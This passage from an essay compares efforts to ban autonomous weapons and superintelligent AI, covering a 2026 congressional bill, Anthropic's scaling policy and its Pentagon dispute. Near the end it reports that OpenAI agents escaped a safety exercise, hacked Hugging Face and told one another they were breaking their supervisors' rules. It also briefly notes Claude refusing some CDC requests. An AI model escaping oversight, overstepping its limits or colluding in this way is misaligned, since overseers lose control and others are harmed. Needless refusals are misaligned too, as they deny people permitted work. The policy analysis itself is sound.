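- A speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to automate AI development.
- The two countries could pause AI development altogether if the risks became too high.

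LawAI argues that the more China expects the United States to hold it back in the long run, the less reason it has to make a deal. China would gain more from an agreement that lifted the chip restrictions in return for slower development. This seems right about bargaining, but if China obtained the chips and then broke the agreement, it could build dangerous systems sooner than it could under the restrictions. The United States would need good verification before making the trade. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be a first step.

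The UN Security Council took up AI on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives urged the UN to act. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had recently called for more government oversight of AI.

President Trump had already rejected international controls. He repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. If others adopted the name, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI.

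Trump's argument resembles the position of the governments that were ahead of Britain in aeronautics in 1907 and opposed renewing the balloon ban. A government that expects to win a race has little reason to call it off unless it believes, as supporters of the superintelligence ban do, that winning would also be dangerous. Sanders thought Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of slowing down.

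Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington the same week, and AI safety was on the agenda. Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi.

### After the November elections

Cappelletti wrote in September that the act was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Sanders was also thinking of the coming elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

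Congress had not passed the act by early December. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house, including many Republicans.

Casar now seems to want a narrower law first. On 6 November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. The timing suggests the estimate influenced him, although the September act already covered AI that automates AI research. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. He also said developers should not be free to pursue self-improvement "until we have better control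 on the situation". That sounds like a conditional ban, which would be easier to defend than the permanent one in the September act.

A narrower bill would still need a definition. Reason reports that the September act uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he referred to that act. AI companies are automating their research gradually. First a model suggests a few lines of code and an engineer checks them. Later it writes whole programs, then runs experiments overnight, and eventually it might choose the experiments and train its successor with nobody involved. Lawmakers would have to choose which step to forbid, the same difficulty that Anderson and Waxman saw with armed robots.

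Congress could draw the line at the last step and require a person to approve each new training run. That rule would be fairly clear, but a tired manager could approve whatever the system proposed. Drawing the line earlier would prevent more, but it would also ban tools that programmers at these companies use every day. Amodei's speed limit would restrict how fast AI improved, regardless of who did the work, so Congress wouldn't have to choose a step. But regulators would have to measure the speed, and METR could estimate it at Anthropic only because the company let it see internal data.

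## Limits that builders set for themselves

While governments have argued over bans, the organisations that build or buy these technologies have written rules for themselves. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and AI companies have published safety policies since 2023. The two came into conflict in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI in fully autonomous weapons.

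### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons the same month. The revised directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), keeps the original's central rule that weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

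American officials deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because they think the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. A missile fired at a warship far out at sea may need less attention than a drone over a town. In practice, the rule governs design, testing and training more than the moment of firing. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Testers must try it under realistic conditions, and its operators need suitable training and tactics.

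The most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development begins and again before armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

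Many weapons do not need review by these officials. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences such as the Phalanx, which protect ships and bases from sudden attack, but exempts both from the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If so, armed forces may already have weapons that could start choosing their own targets with little more than new orders.

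The directive allows any type of autonomous weapon if the right officials approve it, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the directive helps the United States keep developing these weapons and even sell them abroad, where Washington would lose exclusive control over them. The directive also binds only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, does not have to follow it, and neither do the police or border guards.

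In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the Defense Department's original policy on autonomous weapons, calls the 2023 revision its first major update in a decade. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to help officials through that process, but no major new limits.

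The next revision was meant to be much quicker. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a hasty update could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or left operators less room for judgment. He was warning about what the update might contain, and it could also close the gap that Just Security describes. But the Pentagon is in a hurry. On 2 December, exactly two months after Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

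### Promises to stop at a threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, six months after the pause letter. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a stated threshold, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards before releasing it, and would pause training of more capable models if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

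The policy led Anthropic to tighten security and add filters against requests for help with biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because the company could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. But days earlier, it had revised the policy so that the security standard no longer required it to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders.

Another threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The 2025 versions of the policy measured progress by effective compute, which is the compute used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The company would cross the threshold if two years of such growth happened in one, an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000 times. A projection of such growth was also enough. Once it crossed the threshold, the company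 would have needed security strong enough to keep a foreign government from stealing the model.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the promise to stop training unilaterally. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and would delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while others carried on. OpenAI had similarly reserved the right, in April 2025, to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

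On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what its current models had done. METR had published its estimate of the acceleration five days earlier, and had also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

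Development continued, and in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic described findings from tests of models it had not yet released. The most visible result of crossing the threshold was therefore disclosure. Disclosure has some value, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, and METR could check the claim against internal data. But the 2023 policy had promised much more if a company's safeguards fell behind its models.

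### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company let the armed forces use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them through its software or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

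In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. He wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. His position therefore resembled Heyns's moratorium more than the permanent ban that Human Rights Watch wanted. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

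The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over military operations. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael later said that Anthropic had suggested, at a meeting in December, that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, because a commander under attack could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Still, the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

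American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the directive permits them with approval, so the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause could cover them. If states had agreed in Geneva on a treaty banning these weapons and the United States had joined it, the clause would have excluded them, and Anthropic would not have needed an exception.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

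The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed a formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

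### What competitors accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break and published part of the contract. The contract allows all lawful uses, but the Pentagon may not let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The same week, Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

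OpenAI's limit looks much like Anthropic's, but it depends on rules that the Pentagon can change. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate human judgment and permits fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that it also had practical protections, because its models would run on cloud servers and not on the weapons themselves, and its own security-cleared staff would stay involved. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked.

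Employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. The law at issue in that case was meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

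The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that the company could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin wrote that the remaining issue was "trust". She doubted that the government's distrust was sincere, because it was also discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

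The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

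Katsas had explained part of his reasoning at a hearing in May, saying that the Pentagon would soon need newer models and that "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". This is a better argument than the one about switching Claude off, since Anthropic controls how it trains the next model. It gets some support from a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody suggested malice, but the episode showed that a developer's design choices can get in a government's way. Yet the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and any supplier could change its next model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented,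 had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the same hearing.

Both rulings remain in effect. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on other agencies and Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

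The government's supporters think the dispute is about more than the label. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

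### Whether such limits last

Builders can adopt and revise their own limits quickly. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons 18 months before diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss them, and it revised the text in 2023 without needing Russia's consent. Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in 2024, when the danger had become easier to describe. By comparison, negotiators settled the laser protocol's wording in 1995, and it still permits lasers that burn people to death. Anderson and Waxman had this advantage in mind when they proposed that the United States set standards for its own weapons and let them develop into shared norms.

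A builder can weaken its own rule as easily as strengthen it. Some revisions reflect better knowledge of the technology, and a treaty would be worse if it did not allow them. The 2023 update to the directive was mostly this kind of revision. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 was different, because Kaplan justified it by what competitors were doing. Outsiders can often tell the two kinds of revision apart by the reasons given, but they can't stop either.

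How much the directive has achieved is also hard to know, because its reviews take place inside the Pentagon and the public cannot see how many weapons they have changed or stopped. The testing rules have probably made American weapons more reliable. But the Pentagon wrote the directive to let the armed forces develop autonomous weapons with care, and the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command are consistent with it.

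Anthropic kept its two exceptions although the president and the defence secretary publicly threatened it, and although it told the court that the measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet it gave up its promise to stop training when nobody had threatened it. The most likely explanation is that keeping the training promise would have harmed the company more. Losing the Pentagon meant losing one large customer and some of its contractors, while after a long halt in training Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers. If so, competition is a greater danger to a company's safety policy than a hostile government is.

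The exceptions also restrained only Anthropic. The Pentagon had other suppliers within hours, so the refusal probably did little to delay autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum makes a similar refusal more expensive for the next company. It directs officials to end contracts with firms that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against the policy, and to write contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

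Congress could impose limits that do not depend on any one supplier. A Senate panel has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Any restriction that became law would narrow what "all lawful uses" means in every Pentagon AI contract, including those with companies that never asked for an exception.

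## What the cases have in common

In all seven cases, somebody wanted to limit a technology before it did serious harm.

| Case | What the limit would cover | Evidence of harm at the time | Benefit said to be lost | How far in use | Who could block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Medical knowledge of the injury, hardly any victims | Rangefinders and other useful lasers | Hardly at all, two products close to sale | Any CCW member, in practice the United States | Binding ban, which seems to have held |
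| Call for a weapons ban, 2012 | All fully autonomous weapons | Predictions based on the sensors and software of the time | Fewer civilian deaths, safer soldiers | Limited forms, such as ship defences | States able to build the weapons | No ban, but talks from 2014 |
| Geneva talks, 2014–2026 | At first the whole class, later some weapons, with rules for the rest | An unclear case in Libya, reported deaths in Ukraine | Accuracy, drones that work despite jamming | Partial autonomy common, fully autonomous attacks on people rare | Any of 128 CCW members | Agreement to "elaborate" an instrument |
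| Pause letter, 2023 | Training AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Smaller harms observed, loss of control only predicted | A lead over rivals, research on stronger systems | GPT-4 on sale | Each leading developer | No pause |
| Superintelligence statement and draft treaty, 2025 | Superintelligence, until people could build it safely | Arguments and surveys of researchers | Cures for disease and ageing | Not yet built | The United States and China | No treaty |
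| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with listed abilities | AI agents that broke restrictions and hacked a company | Medical and economic gains | Some listed abilities already present in leading systems | Congress and the president | Not passed by early December |
| Builders' own limits, 2012–2026 | Weapons without senior approval, training without adequate safeguards, Claude in autonomous weapons | Internal tests, doubts about reliability | Military freedom, a place in the AI race | Both technologies in use | The builder | Pentagon rule still in force, Anthropic's promise to stop training dropped |

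Of these cases, only blinding lasers came under a binding international ban. Doctors could describe the injury in advance, the text left nearly all other lasers unrestricted, and the one government opposing the ban changed its position. With only one success, it is hard to say which of these mattered most.

In every case, those who could block the limit also expected to gain from the technology. At a UN meeting in 2018, the countries promoting the benefits of autonomous weapons were those already developing them, according to The Next Web's *AI has already been weaponized* (2018). Opponents of limits cite similar benefits in both debates. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, warned that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. In the weapons debate, the United States had already argued that premature regulation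 could hold back vital AI research, according to Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger*.

*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) identifies eight qualities that seem to help a weapons ban succeed. It helps if the weapon causes needless suffering, cannot be aimed at soldiers alone, and either works poorly or has a good substitute. The ban itself should be clear and narrow, follow earlier rules, have public support and win over enough states. Crootof thought that only public support clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban on superintelligence fares about the same on this list. Many Americans tell pollsters they want one, but the ban's supporters and opponents both expect the technology to be extraordinarily powerful, and nobody has defined it clearly.

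States sometimes give up a useful weapon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that even the threat of poison gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it hard to breathe and aim. Most armies have still avoided gas, partly because they feared the enemy would reply in kind. Germany used it extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate. Such restraint only works if each side can tell what the other is doing, and software makes that difficult because a government could show inspectors a permitted weapon and update its code after they left.

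### Acting now or waiting for proof

A simple model with invented numbers helps illustrate what people disagree about when they argue over timing.

- *p* is the chance that the technology will cause serious harm.
- *H* is the size of that harm.
- *B* is the benefit that a ban gives up.
- *D* is the harm people suffer before the waiting ends.
- *e*₀ is the chance that a ban holds if governments adopt it now, and *e*₁ the chance that it holds if they adopt it later.

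Each choice is worth whatever it gains compared with never banning the technology. A ban adopted now prevents an expected harm of *pH* and costs *B*, but only if it holds:

acting now = *e*₀(*pH* − *B*)

Governments that wait adopt a ban only if the harm turns out to be real. By then people have already suffered *D*, so the ban can prevent only the rest:

waiting = *p* × *e*₁(*H* − *D* − *B*)

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *H* is 100, *B* and *D* are both 10, and *e*₀ is 0.5. Acting now is worth 0.5 × (20 − 10), or 5. Waiting is worth 16*e*₁, so waiting is better only if *e*₁ exceeds about 0.31.

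A later ban can therefore be much less likely to hold and still be the better choice, because governments that wait can keep the technology if it turns out to be harmless. If *e*₁ were also 0.5, waiting would be worth 8. With these numbers, acting now is better only if delay reduces the chance of an effective ban by more than three-eighths, so the case for acting early rests mostly on the claim that delay makes an effective ban less likely.

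| Change to the example | Acting now | Waiting | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 16*e*₁ | *e*₁ above 0.31 |
| *p* = 0.05 | −2.5 | 4*e*₁ | Always |
| *D* = 50 | 5 | 8*e*₁ | *e*₁ above 0.63 |
| *D* = 100 | 5 | −2*e*₁ | Never |

At a risk of 0.05, the expected harm is 5 and the benefit is 10, so an early ban gives up more than it saves. When *D* equals *H*, all the harm has happened before anyone has proof. A ban would then only give up the benefit, so waiting for proof has no value.

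Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is like the last row, since nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. For autonomous weapons, *D* is probably much smaller than *H*, because the first few attacks would do only a small part of the harm that campaigners fear. So the disagreement about those weapons is mostly about *p*, *B* and whether states could still agree on a ban later.

Scharre and Lamberth give reasons why an early ban might be easier or harder to achieve. An army without a weapon does not depend on it and has fewer officials who will defend it. But governments are reluctant to give up something whose value they do not yet know. They may also fail to see how terrible it is, as happened with poison gas and nuclear weapons before anyone used them.

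It is possible to restrain a weapon after it is already in wide use. Japan is the most striking example, though an unusual one. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa family took control of Japan in 1603, the government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, paid them whether or not they made guns, and let production dwindle. This lasted about 250 years, until a better-armed American fleet arrived. Japan's government controlled all the country's gun producers, whereas no government today controls all the producers of AI or drones.

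Among other simplifications, the model assumes that governments recognise harm when it happens, but UN investigators could not tell whether a drone in Libya had picked its own target. If governments recognised a real harm only half the time, waiting would be worth 8*e*₁ instead of 16*e*₁. Governments might also see harm where there was none and ban something useful.

Partial bans change the result even more. Suppose a narrow ban would prevent half the harm and give up only a tenth of the benefit. At a risk of 0.05, adopting it now is worth 0.5 × (2.5 − 1), or 0.75, while the full ban is worth −2.5. A narrow ban can make sense when the risk is too low to justify a broad one, which is a good argument for the two-tier approach.

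A failed ban is also harmless in the model. Anderson and Waxman feared that law-abiding states would obey a ban and others would not, while Renic and colleagues think that even a failed rule can help later lawmakers. Unlike in Bostrom's model, the technology does not become safer while governments wait. *e*₁ may also depend on *D*, because a disaster can persuade governments that had resisted a ban. A bad enough disaster might make a later ban very likely to hold, but by then there would be less harm left to prevent.

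### Definitions that miss and definitions that catch too much

Governments that act early have to define something nobody has built. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected 12 definitions from states and international organisations. Britain's definition described a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France's required a total absence of human supervision and added that such weapons did not exist. A ban using either definition would have exempted nearly everything armies were buying. The campaign group Article 36 complained that Britain could promise not to develop "such weapons" without limiting its actual plans.

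An early ban can also define the technology by the wrong detail. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas. In the First World War, Germany released gas from canisters, which the wording did not cover.

Crootof's definition covers any weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on information it gathers and constraints set in advance. By this definition, several armies already had autonomous weapons in 2015, including Chinese and Russian sea mines that determine when to launch a torpedo. Crootof concluded that such weapons could not be inherently illegal, since armies were using some of them lawfully and with little criticism. Crootof also concluded that states would be reluctant to give them up. Two years earlier, the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher had called a ban "premature since no such weapons have even left the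 drawing board". Campaigners had to answer both the objection that the weapons did not exist and the objection that they were already in use.

The AI proposals have the same difficulty. The definitions in MIRI's draft treaty and the 2025 statement are hard to apply, while the 2026 act's list of precursor characteristics covers systems already in use. Reason made that complaint in the headline *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), only three years after critics of the pause letter had called its fears imaginary.

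Better drafting will not settle every dispute over definitions, because governments know what they stand to lose under each one. DIIS's *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* notes that states define autonomy partly according to their own technology and strategic interests. AI companies have a similar reason to favour a definition of superintelligence that their own products do not meet. *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Koniar, 2024) argues that neither definitions based on a machine's relation to people nor those based on how complex its decisions are are good enough to regulate with.

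Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating something that inspectors can see. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A limit on training compute works the same way.

Scharre and Lamberth also think early bans work better when they focus on a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details that may change. The laser protocol did this by banning lasers "specifically designed" to blind. This approach is less useful for a general-purpose AI system, which its developers design to do many things.

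### Four ways to write a prohibition

Delegates in Geneva have argued for years about whether they must define autonomous weapons before banning them. India says they must, because states need to know what they are regulating. Pakistan and Palestine disagree, partly because autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to existing weapons. Laura Bruun, a researcher at SIPRI, sided largely with the second view in *Reinventing the wheel?*, a June 2024 article on the ICRC's blog that draws three lessons from earlier arms control treaties.

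Bruun's first lesson is that a prohibition can cover certain functions, effects or uses instead of a class of weapon, and states have adopted bans of each kind. She writes only about weapons, but the proposals on AI fall into much the same groups.

| What the ban describes | Example from weapons treaties | Similar proposal on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | Cluster munitions | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations |
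| A function | Mines that explode when a person comes near | Systems that automate AI research |
| An effect | Weapons that permanently blind | Systems able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| A use | Dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft among civilians | Using AI to design biological weapons |

Bruun thinks functions are the most promising basis for rules on autonomous weapons. States could forbid any autonomous function, in any weapon, that leaves the user without the necessary control over targeting. This avoids the question of what counts as an autonomous weapon, but not the old dispute over how much control is necessary.

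Her second lesson concerns the weapons that a treaty would still allow. The laws of war require armies to take "feasible precautions" to spare civilians, and states disagree about what this demands of someone using an autonomous weapon. Earlier treaties turned general duties like this into specific ones, such as fencing and marking minefields or training soldiers to avoid blinding people with lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly limit where and for how long armies may use them, and against what targets. This may be the easiest part to negotiate, because states would not have to accept a new principle.

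The third lesson is that states can restrict weapons more than the laws of war require. They restricted landmines partly because they found them inhumane. But Bruun believes that national interests have shaped the final texts more than anything else, and that the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons armies did not want. The American laser programmes are an exception. Still, the pattern suggests that clever wording is unlikely to overcome opposition from a government that wants the weapon.

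The new Geneva mandate allows for Bruun's suggestions. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that Julien Thoni, who presided over the November conference, said the next two years should settle which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate.

### What would change people's minds

Some participants hold positions that evidence could change. Arkin's position depends on whether autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths, which armies could eventually measure, and Amodei's depends on how reliable Claude is.

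Others hold views that no test could change. Some object in principle to killing by machine, an objection Taddeo and Blanchard link to human dignity. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* argues just as firmly for the other side, saying that what matters is whether people use a weapon lawfully. On that view, if a commander sent an autonomous drone to massacre civilians, the crime would count against the commander, not the drone. The two sides could agree on every fact about a war and be no closer to agreeing on a ban.

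Many sceptics wanted to see the weapons before banning them. Campaigners can now meet that demand. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told AFP that the technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". But the first reported victims and the best evidence that autonomy helps drones reach their targets came from the same war. By the time there is proof that a technology is harmful, there tends to be proof that it is useful too, and the governments that can block a treaty may care more about its usefulness.

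The 2023 pause letter made few claims that critics could test. It phrased its most serious warnings as questions, such as whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Sanders's staff quoted that passage in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

By September 2026 Sanders could point to an actual incident. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that escaped during a safety exercise had hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and had acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Sanders also uses the industry's own warnings as evidence, telling reporters that if its leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

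The attack on Hugging Face did real but small harm, so the sponsors' disagreement with Reason is partly about how much harm is enough to justify acting. Someone who expects a series of worsening accidents can reasonably wait for a more serious one, but someone who thinks the first serious accident could leave no chance to act afterward will want to act after a small one.

The 2025 statement and MIRI's draft treaty call for evidence of safety. Supporters of a ban might doubt a good safety record if it came only from weaker systems, while developers may say they cannot learn to control stronger systems without building them.

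Companies can also say in advance what evidence would make them stop. According to Roll Call, Casar objects to letting them decide this based on their own tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry". Naming a threshold years ahead may not prevent disputes over what to do once it is crossed. For example, Anthropic and its critics could agree that the company had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research but disagree about its next step.

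## Where the comparison fails

Autonomous weapons and frontier AI differ in at least seven ways that matter for a ban. Some make a ban on superintelligence harder to achieve than a ban on autonomous weapons, and others make it easier.

| Difference | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and attacking targets | Almost any mental work | Harder |
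| Builders | Armies buy from many makers | A few companies | Easier, unless governments treat AI as national power |
| Verification | Software inside common drones | Training needs thousands of scarce chips | Easier for now |
| Existing law | The laws of war | Very little on development | Harder |
| Harm | Visible, and later law can respond | Possibly irreversible | More urgent, but harder to win support for |
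| Interests | A weapon that works helps its owner | Uncontrolled AI helps nobody, but getting close may pay | Easier only if leaders think the next step is dangerous |
| Membership | A partial treaty still does some good | One leading developer outside could defeat it | Harder |

### One purpose or many

A treaty against autonomous weapons would take very little away from civilians. Companies could still sell drones that film weddings or spray crops, because the treaty would cover only weapons. But frontier AI has no separate military version to ban, because the same model can help a mathematician with a proof, a doctor with a diagnosis and a hacker with an attack.

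Even nuclear technology is easier than AI to separate into civilian and military uses. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium and without anyone extracting plutonium from its fuel. The United States therefore seeks energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI development has no comparable step that only a weapon-maker needs.

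Scharre and Lamberth compare a military promise of "no AI" to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century. No government could have kept such a promise, or even defined what it covered, since railways and merchant ships could carry troops. But states managed to ban particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. A ban on AI would likewise have to target one part of the technology.

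A ban or pause on advanced AI would also need a limit that governments could keep to under pressure. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought the strongest limits were "qualitative and not a matter of degree". Armies could agree on "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule that no machine may choose to kill a person is fairly close to "no gas", but a limit of 10²⁴ training operations is closer to "some gas", because nothing special happens to a model at that number and a government can always argue for a slightly higher one.

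Many more people have something to lose from an AI ban than from a weapons ban. The ban proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence would at least let doctors and mathematicians keep the models they have, and they would lose only the improvements that depended on superintelligence.

### Armies and companies

A government that bans a weapon restrains its own army, but one that restricts frontier AI mostly restrains private companies. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, most of them American or Chinese, whereas far more countries can make or buy armed drones.

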